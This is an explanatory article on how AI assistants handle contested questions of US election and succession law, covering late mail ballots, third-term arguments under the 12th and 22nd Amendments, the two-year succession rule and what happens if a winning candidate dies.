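# How AI assistants should answer contested questions about election and succession law

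## What makes a question about election or succession law contested?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from a very large body of text. People ask them about election law, which governs who may vote, who may run and which ballots count, and about succession law, which governs who takes over an office when its holder dies, resigns or cannot serve. Many of these questions have an answer that any competent election lawyer would give. Some had a different answer a year ago. A few have never come before a court, and on others the law is clear but a large part of the public rejects it. In everyday speech, people call most of these questions "contested", though they need quite different answers.

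Most research on assistants' answers comes from the United States and covers voting procedure (registration, deadlines and polling places). It covers constitutional questions, such as whether a given person may be president, much less often, so accurate answers about deadlines are only weak evidence that an assistant will answer accurately about eligibility.

### Five kinds of question

Mississippi's rule on late mail ballots is a useful case because its legal status has changed more than once in six years. A 2020 state law lets officials count absentee ballots that are postmarked by Election Day and arrive within five business days. The Republican National Committee sued, arguing that the federal statutes setting a single national Election Day require ballots to arrive by then. NBC Palm Springs' *Supreme Court Upholds Mail-In Ballot Grace Periods in Narrow 5-4 Decision* (2026) reports that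 a federal district court upheld the law and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Mississippi, five votes to four, in *Watson v. Republican National Committee*. According to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026), the majority held that under federal law voters must choose on Election Day, but officials have no deadline for receiving the ballots.

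Questions about election and succession law fall roughly into five kinds, and late ballots supply the examples for two of them:

- Settled and stable: how old must a president be? At least 35, under a clause of the original Constitution that nobody has amended.
- Settled but conditional or local: will an ordinary mail ballot count if it arrives three days late? In Illinois yes, given a timely postmark; in Ohio, which has dropped its grace period, no.
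- Recently changed or in litigation: does federal law forbid states to count late-arriving ballots? The Fifth Circuit held that it does, and since 29 June 2026 the answer is no.
- Open: can the Speaker of the House become acting president? A federal statute provides for it, and no court has ruled on whether the Constitution allows it.
- Legally settled but politically disputed: did Joe Biden lawfully win the 2020 election? Yes, though Donald Trump and many of his supporters still deny it.

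A question is settled when its answer follows from clear text or a binding ruling, even if politicians dispute it. It is open when no binding ruling decides it and qualified lawyers disagree on the answer.

Whether the Speaker can be in the line of presidential succession is an open legal question. If the president and vice president are both gone, Article II of the Constitution lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President". The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 names the Speaker first, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the members of the cabinet. Critics, starting with James Madison in 1792, have objected that a legislator is not an "Officer" in the Constitution's sense. Defenders reply that the Congress of 1792, which included many framers, put those same two legislators in the line of succession. Both arguments have a basis in text and history, and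 no judge has had to choose between them because no succession has ever gone past the vice president.

The kinds overlap, and small changes in wording can carry a question from one to another. "May states count late ballots?" now has a settled national answer, while "will mine count?" depends on the state. The ruling also became a political dispute within hours: PolitiFact records that Trump called it "very detrimental to honest elections". That is a complaint about what the law should be, and an assistant can report it without treating the holding as doubtful. (The argument over a third term for a twice-elected president is harder to place, since it mixes a clear rule about elections with disputed theories about other routes into office.)

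### What counts as authority, and who decides when it runs out

Telling a settled question from an open one requires checking the legal sources, which differ in authority. The Constitution outranks every statute, and a valid federal statute outranks state law where the two conflict. The Constitution lets state legislatures set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, and lets Congress override their choices. The question in *Watson* was therefore whether Congress had done so. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Watson v. Republican National Committee et al* (2026) lists the three statutes at issue, which set the day for electing representatives, senators and the president. The Court held that none of them governs the day a ballot arrives.

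A court ruling is hard to place in this ranking because it settles what the other legal texts mean. How far it binds depends on the court. The Fifth Circuit's reading governed federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and the Supreme Court's governs everywhere. Official guidance, such as a secretary of state's website or a handbook for county clerks, applies the law and usually cannot change it, but it is often the most useful thing for a voter to read. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by a group that works on election administration, notes that the office publishing a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. Legal scholarship binds nobody, and it matters most on open questions, which the binding sources leave to argument.

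News reports are not legal authority, and the coverage of *Watson* illustrates the risk of relying on them. NBC Palm Springs reported that states have "constitutional authority" to count late ballots and that the Constitution leaves the matter strictly to state legislatures. The Associated Press story, *Supreme Court ruling gives a reprieve to states with grace periods* (Smyth, 2026), reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion stuck to a narrow question about the federal statutes and did not address the larger contest between Congress and the states. A reader of the NBC story would conclude that Congress could not impose a national receipt deadline, but on the AP account Congress could still try. The two stories also differ on Mississippi's grace period, which is five business days in one and five days in the other. For the election of 3 November 2026, those periods would end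 on Tuesday the 10th and Sunday the 8th, respectively.

When legal authorities give no answer, an election official usually has to act first. A secretary of state may have to decide whether a name goes on the ballot, or a clerk whether to accept a ballot envelope. Courts get involved afterwards if someone with a legal stake sues. In December 2023, Maine's secretary of state and Colorado's supreme court each found Trump ineligible under the Fourteenth Amendment's bar on officials who take part in insurrection. The following March, the US Supreme Court reversed the Colorado decision because it held that states cannot enforce that bar against candidates for federal office. It did not decide whether the bar applied to Trump. A ruling can therefore settle who appears on the ballot without resolving the underlying legal question.

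Some questions go to Congress instead of the courts. Each chamber judges the elections of its own members, and the two together count the electoral votes for president. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, if a president claims to be fit to serve and the vice president and cabinet disagree, Congress decides, and keeping the president from resuming power requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. An assistant has no case law from which to predict how such a vote would go, but it can say which body would hold it.

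### Where an assistant's answer comes from

Developers train a language model on text gathered up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and without outside help the model answers from what it retained of that text. A model with a cutoff in April 2026 could have learned that the Fifth Circuit struck down Mississippi's grace period, but not that the Supreme Court reversed the decision in June. Nothing in the model marks the older ruling as out of date, so the model may give the wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

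Web search is the usual fix. The assistant adds the pages it finds to the user's question and writes its reply from both, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. This helps only if the assistant runs a search, and only as far as the pages are correct and current (an assistant that found only the broad account of *Watson* would probably repeat it). *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from Anchor Change's newsletter on technology and elections, adds that several large news organisations block AI companies' software from reading their sites, so the search has to rely on other sources. Assistants can also get lists of candidates wrong because, as States United note, the lists change with every filing and withdrawal, while assistants retrieve pages only occasionally.

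An expression of doubt can mean that the law is unsettled or that the assistant does not know what the law is. Suppose an assistant writes, "It is unclear whether states may count ballots that arrive after Election Day." In May 2026 that was a fair description of the law, since the case was pending before the Supreme Court. In July, after the Court had ruled, the same sentence described only the assistant's ignorance. More research cannot settle the law, but when only the assistant is unsure, a user can find the answer in two minutes on an official website. A user cannot tell which is meant from phrases like "it is unclear" or "experts disagree." Someone who mistakes the assistant's ignorance for unsettled law may decide that posting a ballot is pointless, and someone who makes the opposite mistake may look for a ruling that does not exist. If the assistant is unsure only because it lacks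 a fact, such as the user's state, it can ask.

A hedge is wording that signals doubt or conditions, such as "probably", "in most states" or "no court has ruled". How good a hedge is depends partly on calibration, the match between the confidence an assistant states and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is easy to apply to ballot deadlines, where someone can check each answer, but harder to apply to the Speaker's place in the succession, because there is no outcome to check against.

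Researchers study assistants mostly through audits, in which they ask several assistants a fixed set of questions and grade the replies, usually against reference answers prepared beforehand. Error rates vary widely between audits. In January and February 2026, States United collected 402 replies from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, most of them to questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and checked the factual claims against official state sources. This method suits questions that an official page can answer. On an open question, the reference answer would have to be something like "no court has decided this, and here is why lawyers disagree", and an assistant that confidently picked a side would fail even if a court later agreed with it.

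### How many people ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults on 12–18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). This is the most direct recent figure, but results from other 2026 surveys ranged from 4% to 44%.

In the United States, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* (2026) surveyed 1,892 registered voters in May, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in March. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about chatbots in general. Anchor Change describes a poll of voters by the Rainey Center, a policy group. In Britain, Opinium's *AI, elections and online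 misinformation* (2026) surveyed 2,005 adults around the local and devolved elections in May, and Local Government Lawyer reported the results. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* covers only Scotland.

| Survey | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | First place to check whether midterm news is true | 4% of US adults chose a chatbot |
| Van Green | Using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% of US adults |
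| Anchor Change | Ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% of US voters |
| AP-NORC | Getting information about the government from a chatbot at least daily | 11% of US adults |
| Pew Research Center | Using chatbots to get news | 13% of US adults |
| Caucus AI | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of US registered voters |
| Local Government Lawyer | Using a chatbot or AI search for information about the May elections | 20% of UK adults |
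| Election Analysis | Using chatbots for any election-related purpose | 71% in Scotland never did |
| Verasight | Reasons for using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | 44% of US adults gave one; 56% never do |

The wording probably explains much of the spread. Verasight asked people why they used chatbots for political information and listed "I never use chatbots" among the choices. That format assumes use and may count someone who tried a chatbot once. The Rainey Center's question also covered respondents' entire past and got 9%. The samples differ too, so the comparison is rough. A British survey of 2,499 adults from the 2024 general election gives a cleaner test because the same people answered two differently worded questions. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to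 seek information relevant to their vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that only 9% named chatbots when the survey asked where they got political information.

Sources also report the same research differently. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that 42% of chatbot users search for information with chatbots, while States United, drawing on the same Pew research, reports about four in ten of all adults. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, NPR's version implies roughly half as many people.

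Few of these people are asking about law in the strict sense. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the 427 people in Pew's October survey who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. None of the figures separates out questions about who may run for office or who takes over, though some of the fact-checking must concern them.

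Counts of chatbot users also leave out people who see AI answers without seeking them. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often places an AI-written summary above its results, though how often it does so for political searches is unknown. States United cites a finding that 60% of US adults read such summaries when they appear. The number of people who get election information from a language model may therefore be several times the 8% who say they used a chatbot for it.

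## Can a twice-elected president serve again, and what should an assistant say?

Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 and 2024, and since returning to office he has often talked about a third term. People who ask an assistant whether he can have one are usually asking two legal questions at once. It is settled that he cannot be elected a third time, but whether he could hold the office again without being elected to it is still an open question.

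The 22nd Amendment, ratified in 1951 after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections in a row, begins, "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice." It limits how many times a person can be elected but not how many years they can serve. The 12th Amendment, ratified in 1804, says that "no person constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" is eligible for the vice presidency. Most of the argument is over whether someone the 22nd Amendment bars from being elected again is also "ineligible to the office" under the 12th.

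### A third election

Nobody can lawfully win a third presidential election. Advocates of a third Trump term have tried two ways around this limit, but neither fits the Constitution's wording.

One argument for a third term is that the limit covers only consecutive terms, which would exempt Trump because Joe Biden's term separates his two. Roll Call's *Lawmakers spar over possible Trump third term as president leaves door open* describes a group, the Third Term Project, that is exploring legal challenges on this ground. But the amendment does not contain the word "consecutive" or an equivalent, and the Senate rejected a proposal to add one. *No Third Term* (Vyas, 2026) recounts that Senator Warren Magnuson proposed in March 1947 to bar election for more than two "successive terms", and lost by 50 votes to 34. Legislators of the time knew how to draft the narrower rule, since New Jersey put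 a limit on successive terms for governors in its new constitution the same year it ratified the amendment. The newspaper evidence is more mixed. Papers in Texas, Pennsylvania and Iowa told readers in 1947 that the amendment made no distinction between successive and other terms, while a few notices from 1951 described it as a limit on successive ones. This disagreement matters little, because the text and the Senate vote both count against the consecutive-terms reading.

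Trump made the other argument at a rally in Iowa on 22 October 2026. *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power* (von Lehe, 2026) reports that he claimed "the right to run again" because Democrats had cheated him in 2020. The claim about 2020 is false, and it would not help him if it were true. The amendment limits how many times a person can be elected. If Trump had been cheated out of victory in 2020, he would still have been elected twice, and if that year counted as a win, he would already be over the limit. Later in the speech, he conceded that there was "not a lot of wiggle room".

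His other statements have also gone back and forth. In October 2025 he told reporters, "I'm not allowed to run." Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called the law "very strong" but would not give a plain no. He acknowledged the bar again on a podcast shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. An assistant can report these statements as politics, but a president's opinion of his own eligibility does not change it, and the assistant can say without hedging that he cannot be elected a third time.

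Only another constitutional amendment could change the rule, and that takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In January 2025 Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed one that would allow a third election to a president whose first two terms were not consecutive. Neither chamber has passed it. (The proposal is also awkward for the Third Term Project, since nobody would need it if the existing text already exempted such presidents.)

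### Election as vice president

Suppose Vice President JD Vance runs for president in 2028 with Trump as his running mate, they win, and Vance resigns just after taking the oath. Trump, elected as vice president, would then become president for a third time under the 25th Amendment.

*The Twice and Future President* (Peabody and Gant, 1999), written when Bill Clinton was nearing the end of his second term, sets out the legal case that a twice-elected president might serve again. It lists six possible routes, including the vice presidency, the statutory line of succession, and a choice by the House of Representatives when no candidate has a majority of electoral votes. Peabody and Gant argue mainly that the 22nd Amendment restricts only being elected president, not serving as president. This is hard to fault as a reading of that amendment on its own. The amendment's second clause, on people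 who take over part of someone else's term, refers to anyone who has "held the office of President, or acted as President", so the drafters knew that a person can become or act as president without being elected to the office.

The 12th Amendment is a harder problem for Peabody and Gant, and their answers to it vary in quality. They argue that the word "ineligible", written in 1804, could only have referred to the qualifications in the original Constitution: an age of at least 35, natural-born citizenship and fourteen years' residence. This argument is weak because the clause refers to constitutional ineligibility in general, and a general reference normally includes later additions. If a new amendment raised the minimum age to 40, hardly anyone would argue that a 37-year-old could still be vice president.

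They also suggest that the clause may stop a person from becoming president while leaving them free to act as president, for instance during the president's illness. Even if that is right, it would not help the Vance plan, because a vice president who takes over after the president resigns becomes president.

Peabody and Gant's better answer is that a twice-elected president is ineligible only to be elected to the office, not to hold it. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, opposes the scheme but reads the text the same way. ABA Journal's *Can Trump serve third term?* quotes him calling the choice of "elected" "an unfortunate drafting error". Peabody and Gant admit that the argument can look circular, since a person can reach the presidency through the vice presidency only if that person may be vice president. They respond that the line of succession and a choice by the House both bypass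 the vice presidency. These routes help less than they seem to. The current succession statute covers only people who are "eligible to the office of President under the Constitution", and eligibility is the point in dispute. Peabody and Gant themselves expect the House route to look the most suspect, because it works only if the House's choice of a president is not an election. Their remaining argument is that a person is eligible unless the Constitution makes them ineligible, and the 22nd Amendment never uses the word "eligible".

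Critics dispute this on several grounds, which *The Twice and Future President Revisited* (Peabody, 2016) sorts by what each takes "ineligible" to mean. Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argues that "eligible" has long meant "electable", since the two words share a Latin root and standard dictionaries give one as a meaning of the other. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, adds that readers in 1804 treated them as roughly interchangeable. On this view, someone who cannot be elected president cannot be elected vice president either. The political scientist Matthew Franck reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the 22nd Amendment added twice-elected presidents to the class of ineligible people, alongside immigrants and citizens under 35.

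Both readings have problems. If "eligible" is about elections, the 12th Amendment does not obviously stop a president from nominating a twice-elected predecessor to fill a vacant vice presidency, which the 25th Amendment allows with the approval of Congress. Franck's reading would prevent this, but it is circular because its premise, that a bar on the usual way into an office is a bar on the office, is the point in dispute.

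David Super of Georgetown University relies on history instead, in FactCheck.org's *Legal Scholars Dispute Constitutional ‘Loophole’ for a Third Trump Term*. Before 1804, the runner-up for president became vice president. Every candidate was legally running for president, so one set of qualifications covered both offices. The 12th Amendment created a separate vote for vice president, and its last sentence kept the qualifications identical. This is probably the critics' best point about the text, because it explains that the sentence is there to ensure a vice president can take over as president. It is not quite conclusive, because Peabody and Gant can reply that a twice-elected president meets the qualifications for both offices and is barred only from being elected president again.

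Richard Posner, then a federal judge, suggested that voters who elect a vice president are also conditionally electing that person president, so the 22nd Amendment applies directly to vice-presidential candidates. He called this reading "a little bold" and conceded that the literal text lets former presidents serve as vice president. Peabody objects that the vice presidency is an office in its own right, with duties such as breaking ties in the Senate.

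### What Congress was trying to do in 1947

Both sides can cite the drafting history. The House passed a version under which anyone who had served in any part of two terms would be "ineligible to hold the office of President". The Senate Judiciary Committee preferred a threshold of 365 days in each of two terms, but its version also barred the person from holding the office or acting as president. The Vance plan would fail under either version.

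Magnuson then offered the simpler sentence about elections. He thought the committee's wording was too complicated for the public and unfair to a vice president who becomes president through no choice of his own. Senator Robert Taft objected that such a person might then serve for more than eleven years. On 12 March he proposed a compromise that kept Magnuson's sentence and added the clause about finishing another president's term. The compromise passed the Senate by 59 votes to 23 and the House by 81 to 29.

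Dan Coenen, a law professor who studied the question at length in 2015, thinks it is a strain to find a rule of ineligibility in an amendment from which Congress had removed that word. His argument is strong as a reading of the text but weaker as an account of what Congress intended, since the senators who wanted the change gave reasons unrelated to letting a twice-elected president return. Peabody and Gant found no one in the debates who had thought of that possibility. Congress seems to have overlooked it rather than decided to allow it.

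The critics can also point to the amendment's transitional clause, which let whoever was president when it took effect go on "holding the office" until the end of the term. If the amendment restricted only elections, no sitting president needed that permission. But the clause may be left over from the drafts that did restrict service, so it is weak support for their reading.

The critics' argument from purpose is easier to follow and, to many lawyers, more persuasive. Magnuson told the Senate that the aim was to stop a man from using the presidency "to perpetuate himself in office". The UnPopulist's *Nice Try, President Trump, But There Is No Third-Term Presidential Loophole* notes that nothing limits how often a person may be elected vice president, so the loophole would let a president with willing running mates stay in office for life. It would also make the order of events matter in a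 way no sensible drafter could want. A president who had won two elections could then inherit a whole term, even though a vice president who had inherited most of a term could not then win two elections.

Peabody answers that the amendment's purpose is hard to determine. Roosevelt's opponents might have objected to his third term, his four victories in a row or his use of power generally. In a 1949 poll, 49% opposed a ban on third terms and 43% supported it. Where the words are clear and the purpose is vague, he would put the burden on those who want to depart from the words. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know exactly how many years Congress had in mind, but a weaker one to the president-for-life objection, which assumes only that Congress meant to impose some limit.

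### Succession as Speaker of the House

The House can choose anyone as Speaker, apparently even a nonmember, though it has never chosen one. If the president and vice president then resigned, the Presidential Succession Act would make the Speaker acting president. The 12th Amendment's eligibility rule covers only vice presidents. Bomboy (2024), in *The 22nd Amendment and Presidential Service Beyond Two Terms*, cites the Library of Congress's annotated Constitution, which says that neither the 12th nor the 22nd Amendment addresses a two-term president who becomes Speaker.

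The Presidential Succession Act applies to a Speaker only if he or she is "eligible" to be president, so this route depends on the same disputed word as the vice-presidential one. Congress could remove the condition by ordinary legislation. Amar, who rejects the vice-presidential route, told the Wall Street Journal that this would open "a possible loophole" for members of the cabinet, because a president could make Trump secretary of state and everyone ahead of him in line could step aside. The change would also help a Speaker, subject to the older doubt, described in the previous section, about whether legislators may be in the line of succession at all. *Donald Trump, Steve Bannon keep talking about a 3rd term* (Jacobson, 2025) describes the Speaker route without mentioning the eligibility condition, so an assistant that took its answer from that article would leave out the main legal obstacle.

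The table shows the result for each route under the main readings of "ineligible". The results in the last column hold if Congress leaves the Succession Act as it is and a Speaker can succeed to the presidency.

| Who is "ineligible" | Elected vice president | Appointed vice president | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People barred from serving by any route (Peabody and Gant) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
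| People who cannot be elected president (Amar, Volokh) | Barred | Arguably allowed | Barred by statute |
| The same people, but for every route into the office (Franck) | Barred | Barred | Barred by statute |

### Rulings, official statements and the weight of opinion

No court has decided whether a twice-elected president can serve again. In 1999 Peabody and Gant found no reported decision that depended on the meaning of the 22nd Amendment, and LADbible's *AI weighs in on legal loophole* (October 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has still not ruled on the vice-presidential plan. Judges have mentioned the amendment in passing, in remarks that are not binding. In 1997 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit said, in a case about California legislators, that the amendment "imposes a lifetime ban on the office of the President". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a 2024 gun case that Vyas discusses,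 wrote of "a maximum of two elected terms". The Ninth Circuit's phrase would rule out serving again, while Kavanaugh's, like the amendment, refers only to being elected and leaves the question open.

The nearest thing to an official opinion dates from 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower, near the end of his second term, joked to reporters that someone might find out whether he could run for vice president. Two weeks later he said a note from the Justice Department had told him it was "absolutely legal". Nobody has produced the note. When Peabody and Gant wrote to William Rogers, Eisenhower's attorney general, he replied that he remembered no such report and thought the idea outrageous. But the New York Times had reported in 1960 that Rogers had studied the question and approved. Eisenhower's own circle seems to have believed that he could serve as vice president but could not succeed to the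 presidency. Trump said in October 2025 that he would be "allowed" to use the vice-presidential route, then ruled it out as "too cute".

Most of the scholars whom journalists have quoted since 2024 reject that route, with varying confidence. Super calls the case for it implausible, and Kermit Roosevelt of the University of Pennsylvania says its odds of succeeding in court are "extremely low". Deborah Pearlstein of Princeton thinks the history leaves no room for debate. Ilya Somin of George Mason University is more cautious. He says in *Can Donald Trump become a three-term president?* (Jacobson, 2025) that the best reading makes Trump ineligible, but that "the issue is not airtight".

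On the other side, Gant still expects that the Supreme Court would agree with him. In The Bulwark's *Think Trump Can’t Run Again in 2028?*, Berin Szóka, who runs a technology policy group and plainly dreads the result, argues that the only obstacles are political. He also notes that Michael McConnell of Stanford calls the scenario silly but accepts that Trump could "theoretically" do it. Nobody appears to have polled constitutional lawyers, and reporters do not pick their experts at random, so an assistant should claim little more than "most scholars who have commented." The minority also includes Peabody, Gant and Coenen, who have written some of the most detailed work on the subject, which is a reason not to call the view fringe.

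If a twice-elected president ran again, state election officials would face the question first, and lawsuits would follow immediately. Frank Bowman of the University of Missouri thinks challenges to Trump's candidacy should succeed, but he does not promise that they would. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the Colorado ballot case might help Trump, though Szóka doubts it would cover a direct attempt at a third election. Unlike the Fourteenth Amendment, he reasons, the 22nd has no enforcement clause and depends only on how many times a person has been elected. Congress would also have a chance to decide the question in January, when it counted the electoral votes.

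### How El Salvador's answer changed

In August 2021 the standard answer to "Can President Nayib Bukele run again in 2024?" was no. El Salvador's constitution barred candidates who had been president for more than six months of the "immediately preceding" term, and another article forbade a president to stay in office even a day beyond the five-year term. In 2014 the constitutional chamber of the supreme court had also held that a former president must wait ten years before returning.

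On 3 September 2021 the same chamber ruled that he could run. It read the "preceding" term as the one before the president's current term. For an election in 2024, that meant 2014 to 2019, when Bukele was not president. Four months before the ruling, Bukele's allies in the legislature had dismissed the chamber's five judges and installed replacements. Bukele took leave from office six months before the new term began, as the ruling required, and won in February 2024 with more than 80% of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to amend the constitution to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen the term to six years.

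The right answer therefore changed from no, to yes under a ruling that many lawyers thought indefensible, and then to yes under the constitution's text. The middle period is the hardest for an assistant because the binding ruling conflicted with the clear text. An assistant asked in 2022 whether Bukele could run should have said first that the court had allowed it, since the ruling decided who would be on the ballot. It should also have said that the ruling contradicted the court's earlier decision and that the president's allies had chosen the judges who issued it.

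American courts could allow the vice-presidential route more easily than a third election. A court could allow that route by adopting one of the existing readings of "ineligible", but it would have to add a word to the 22nd Amendment to allow a third election. An assistant can therefore be much surer that its answer on a third election will last, and it should state the date as of which its other answers hold.

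### What assistants replied in 2026

A few published replies show what can go wrong. They are only examples, because nobody sampled them systematically and the same model may answer differently on another day.

By May 2026, the AI company Opper had asked six models to vote yes or no on whether Trump could "run again in 2028", under the title *Is there a slight chance or any other loophole in law*. Five voted no, which is correct, since running again means seeking a third election. Their reasons differed. Sonar Pro wrote "No legal loopholes exist" and never mentioned the vice presidency. That is defensible as a reply to the exact question, but many readers would take it to cover every route. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both stated as fact that the 12th Amendment rules out the vice presidency, which presents one side of an open dispute as law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the amendment "would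 likely bar" the move, and GPT-5.4 called such theories "highly disputed", so both expressed doubt where the law is unsettled. None of the six explained why a lawyer might think the route was open.

Gemini 3.1 Pro voted yes. It read the 22nd Amendment correctly, but it treated the 2024 election as still to come and concluded that Trump had been elected only once. Grok made a similar mistake, writing "If he wins in 2024", but still voted correctly. Opper's summary credited Gemini with a "literalist approach", which wrongly suggested that the models had disagreed about the law.

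LADbible asked an unnamed AI about the Vance plan. The AI answered "almost certainly not", but warned that scholars debate the point and that the Supreme Court would probably have to hear it. "Almost certainly" could refer to the law or to the plan's overall chance of success. The plan needs a nominee willing to give up the presidency, an electorate willing to go along and a favourable court, so it can be very unlikely to succeed even if the legal question is fairly close. An assistant should give the two judgements separately.

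Asked in December 2026 whether Trump can have a third term, an assistant could reply:

> Trump cannot be elected president again. He won in 2016 and 2024, and the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected more than twice, whether or not the terms were consecutive. Only a new constitutional amendment could change that. It is unsettled whether he could return without being elected president, for example by becoming vice president and taking over after a resignation. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on this. Most legal scholars who have commented think the Constitution forbids it, because the 12th Amendment requires a vice president to be eligible for the presidency. A serious minority disagree, because the 22nd Amendment limits elections and does not mention service. If he tried, state officials would first decide whether to put him on the ballot. The courts, and probably the Supreme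 Court, would review their decisions, and Congress could face the issue when it counted the electoral votes.

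## How can the date change who may run or who takes over?

The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, whatever the date. The date can matter under its second clause, under which a successor who serves more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once. If Vice President JD Vance took over from Donald Trump on 19 January 2027 and served out the term, he could win one presidential election after that, but he could win two if he took over on the afternoon of the 20th.

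When the law makes eligibility or succession depend on the date, anyone can work out in advance when the answer will change. Changes that come from a court ruling or new legislation are harder to predict. An assistant can know all the rules and still get a date-dependent question wrong by applying the rule for a different day.

### The two-year rule

Under the second clause, anyone who has served more than two years of a term that someone else won can win only one presidential election. Trump's term runs from noon on 20 January 2025 to noon on 20 January 2029, so its midpoint is noon on 20 January 2027. The limit applies to a successor who takes over before the midpoint and completes the term, but not to one who takes over exactly at the midpoint, because that person serves only two years.

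The limit takes effect at the second election. Suppose Vance took over in early December 2026 and won in November 2028. On election day he would have served about a month less than two years of Trump's term, but that would not matter, because even a successor who has passed the two-year mark may win once. By 2032 he would have completed Trump's term and could not win again. (For a former president who had already won once, the limit would come an election sooner.)

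One day can therefore change how long a successor may serve by almost four years. A successor who took over on 19 January 2027 could serve a little over six years in all, and one who took over the next afternoon could serve almost ten. At the time of ratification, newspapers told readers that ten years was the practical maximum, as Vyas found.

Time spent acting as president also counts toward the two years, so a vice president who stands in during the president's surgery uses up a little of that time. No court has considered whether separate periods are added together, though the wording suggests they are.

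Gerald Ford took over in August 1974 and served nearly two and a half years of Richard Nixon's second term, so if he had won in 1976, he could not have won again in 1980. Lyndon Johnson took over in November 1963 with 14 months of John Kennedy's term left, so he could lawfully have sought a second victory in 1968. Explainers on the web get parts of this law wrong. PolicyRisk, for example, states that Ford served less than two years of Nixon's term and could have won two elections of his own.

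A smaller but more common mistake is to confuse running for president with being elected. Global News gives the right cut-off for Vance, January 2027, but says the amendment limits how often he could run. It limits how often a person can be elected, so if Vance took over before that date, ran in 2028 and lost, he could run again in 2032.

### When a winning candidate dies

Americans will next vote for president on 7 November 2028. Strictly, they will choose 538 electors, who meet in their own states on 19 December to elect the president and vice president. Congress counts the electors' votes on 6 January 2029, and the new term starts at noon on 20 January. If the winner died, who became president would depend on which of these dates had passed.

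| When the winner dies | Who takes over | Main authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the electors vote | Whoever the electors choose, probably the party's replacement | Party rules and state laws on electors | Partly open |
| After they vote, before the count | Probably the vice president-elect | 20th Amendment | Open, but most scholars agree |
| After the count, before inauguration | The vice president-elect | 20th Amendment | Settled |
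| After the term begins | The vice president | 25th Amendment | Settled |

In 2022, Congress moved the electors' meeting from a Monday to a Tuesday. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) gives the new rule. An assistant that relied on the Service's older guide for members of Congress, *Presidential Elections* (2020), would date the 2028 meeting a day too early.

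Nobody is legally president-elect until the electors vote, although people commonly use the title earlier. If the winning candidate died before that vote, the candidate's party would choose a replacement. Democrats would do so by majority vote at a special meeting of their national committee, while Republicans could use their committee or reconvene their convention. Neither party's rules automatically promote the running mate. An assistant that answered "the vice president-elect takes over" would be applying a rule for deaths in January to a death in November.

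Electors might not accept the party's replacement for a candidate who has died. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court let states punish or replace electors who break a pledge to vote for their party's candidate, but it left open whether a state could bind an elector to a candidate who had died. The Congressional Research Service thinks an elector could justifiably argue that the death ended the obligation. If the dead candidate had won 300 electors and 31 of them refused to back the replacement, the replacement would have 269 votes, one short of a majority.

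The only precedent is the case of Horace Greeley, who lost to Ulysses Grant in 1872 and died on 29 November, before the electors met. His party named no replacement. Of his 66 electors, 63 voted for other people and three voted for him anyway. When Congress counted the votes in February 1873, it left those three out, "the said Horace Greeley having died before the votes were cast". The two chambers had disagreed about them, but under the rule then in force either chamber could exclude a vote. Grant had won in a landslide, so the decision did not affect the result.

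The same disagreement would have the opposite result today. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 rewrote the procedure, now in the U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022). One-fifth of the members of each chamber must sign an objection, and both chambers must vote to uphold it. They can reject a vote only if the state did not lawfully certify the elector or if the elector's vote was not "regularly given". The section does not define that phrase, which leaves open whether a vote for a dead candidate is regularly given.

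Congress's reason for rejecting electoral votes also affects how many votes a candidate needs. Suppose 300 electors voted for a dead candidate and 238 for the opponent, and Congress rejected all 300 votes. If Congress rejected them because they were not regularly given, a majority would still be 270, and the opponent would fall short. If it rejected them because the states had not lawfully certified the electors, the total number of electors would drop to 238, and the opponent would win. Before 2022, it was less clear whether rejected votes lowered the number needed for a majority. *Electoral Vote Counts in Congress*, by Halstead, Welborn and Burkes, traces this question through past counts.

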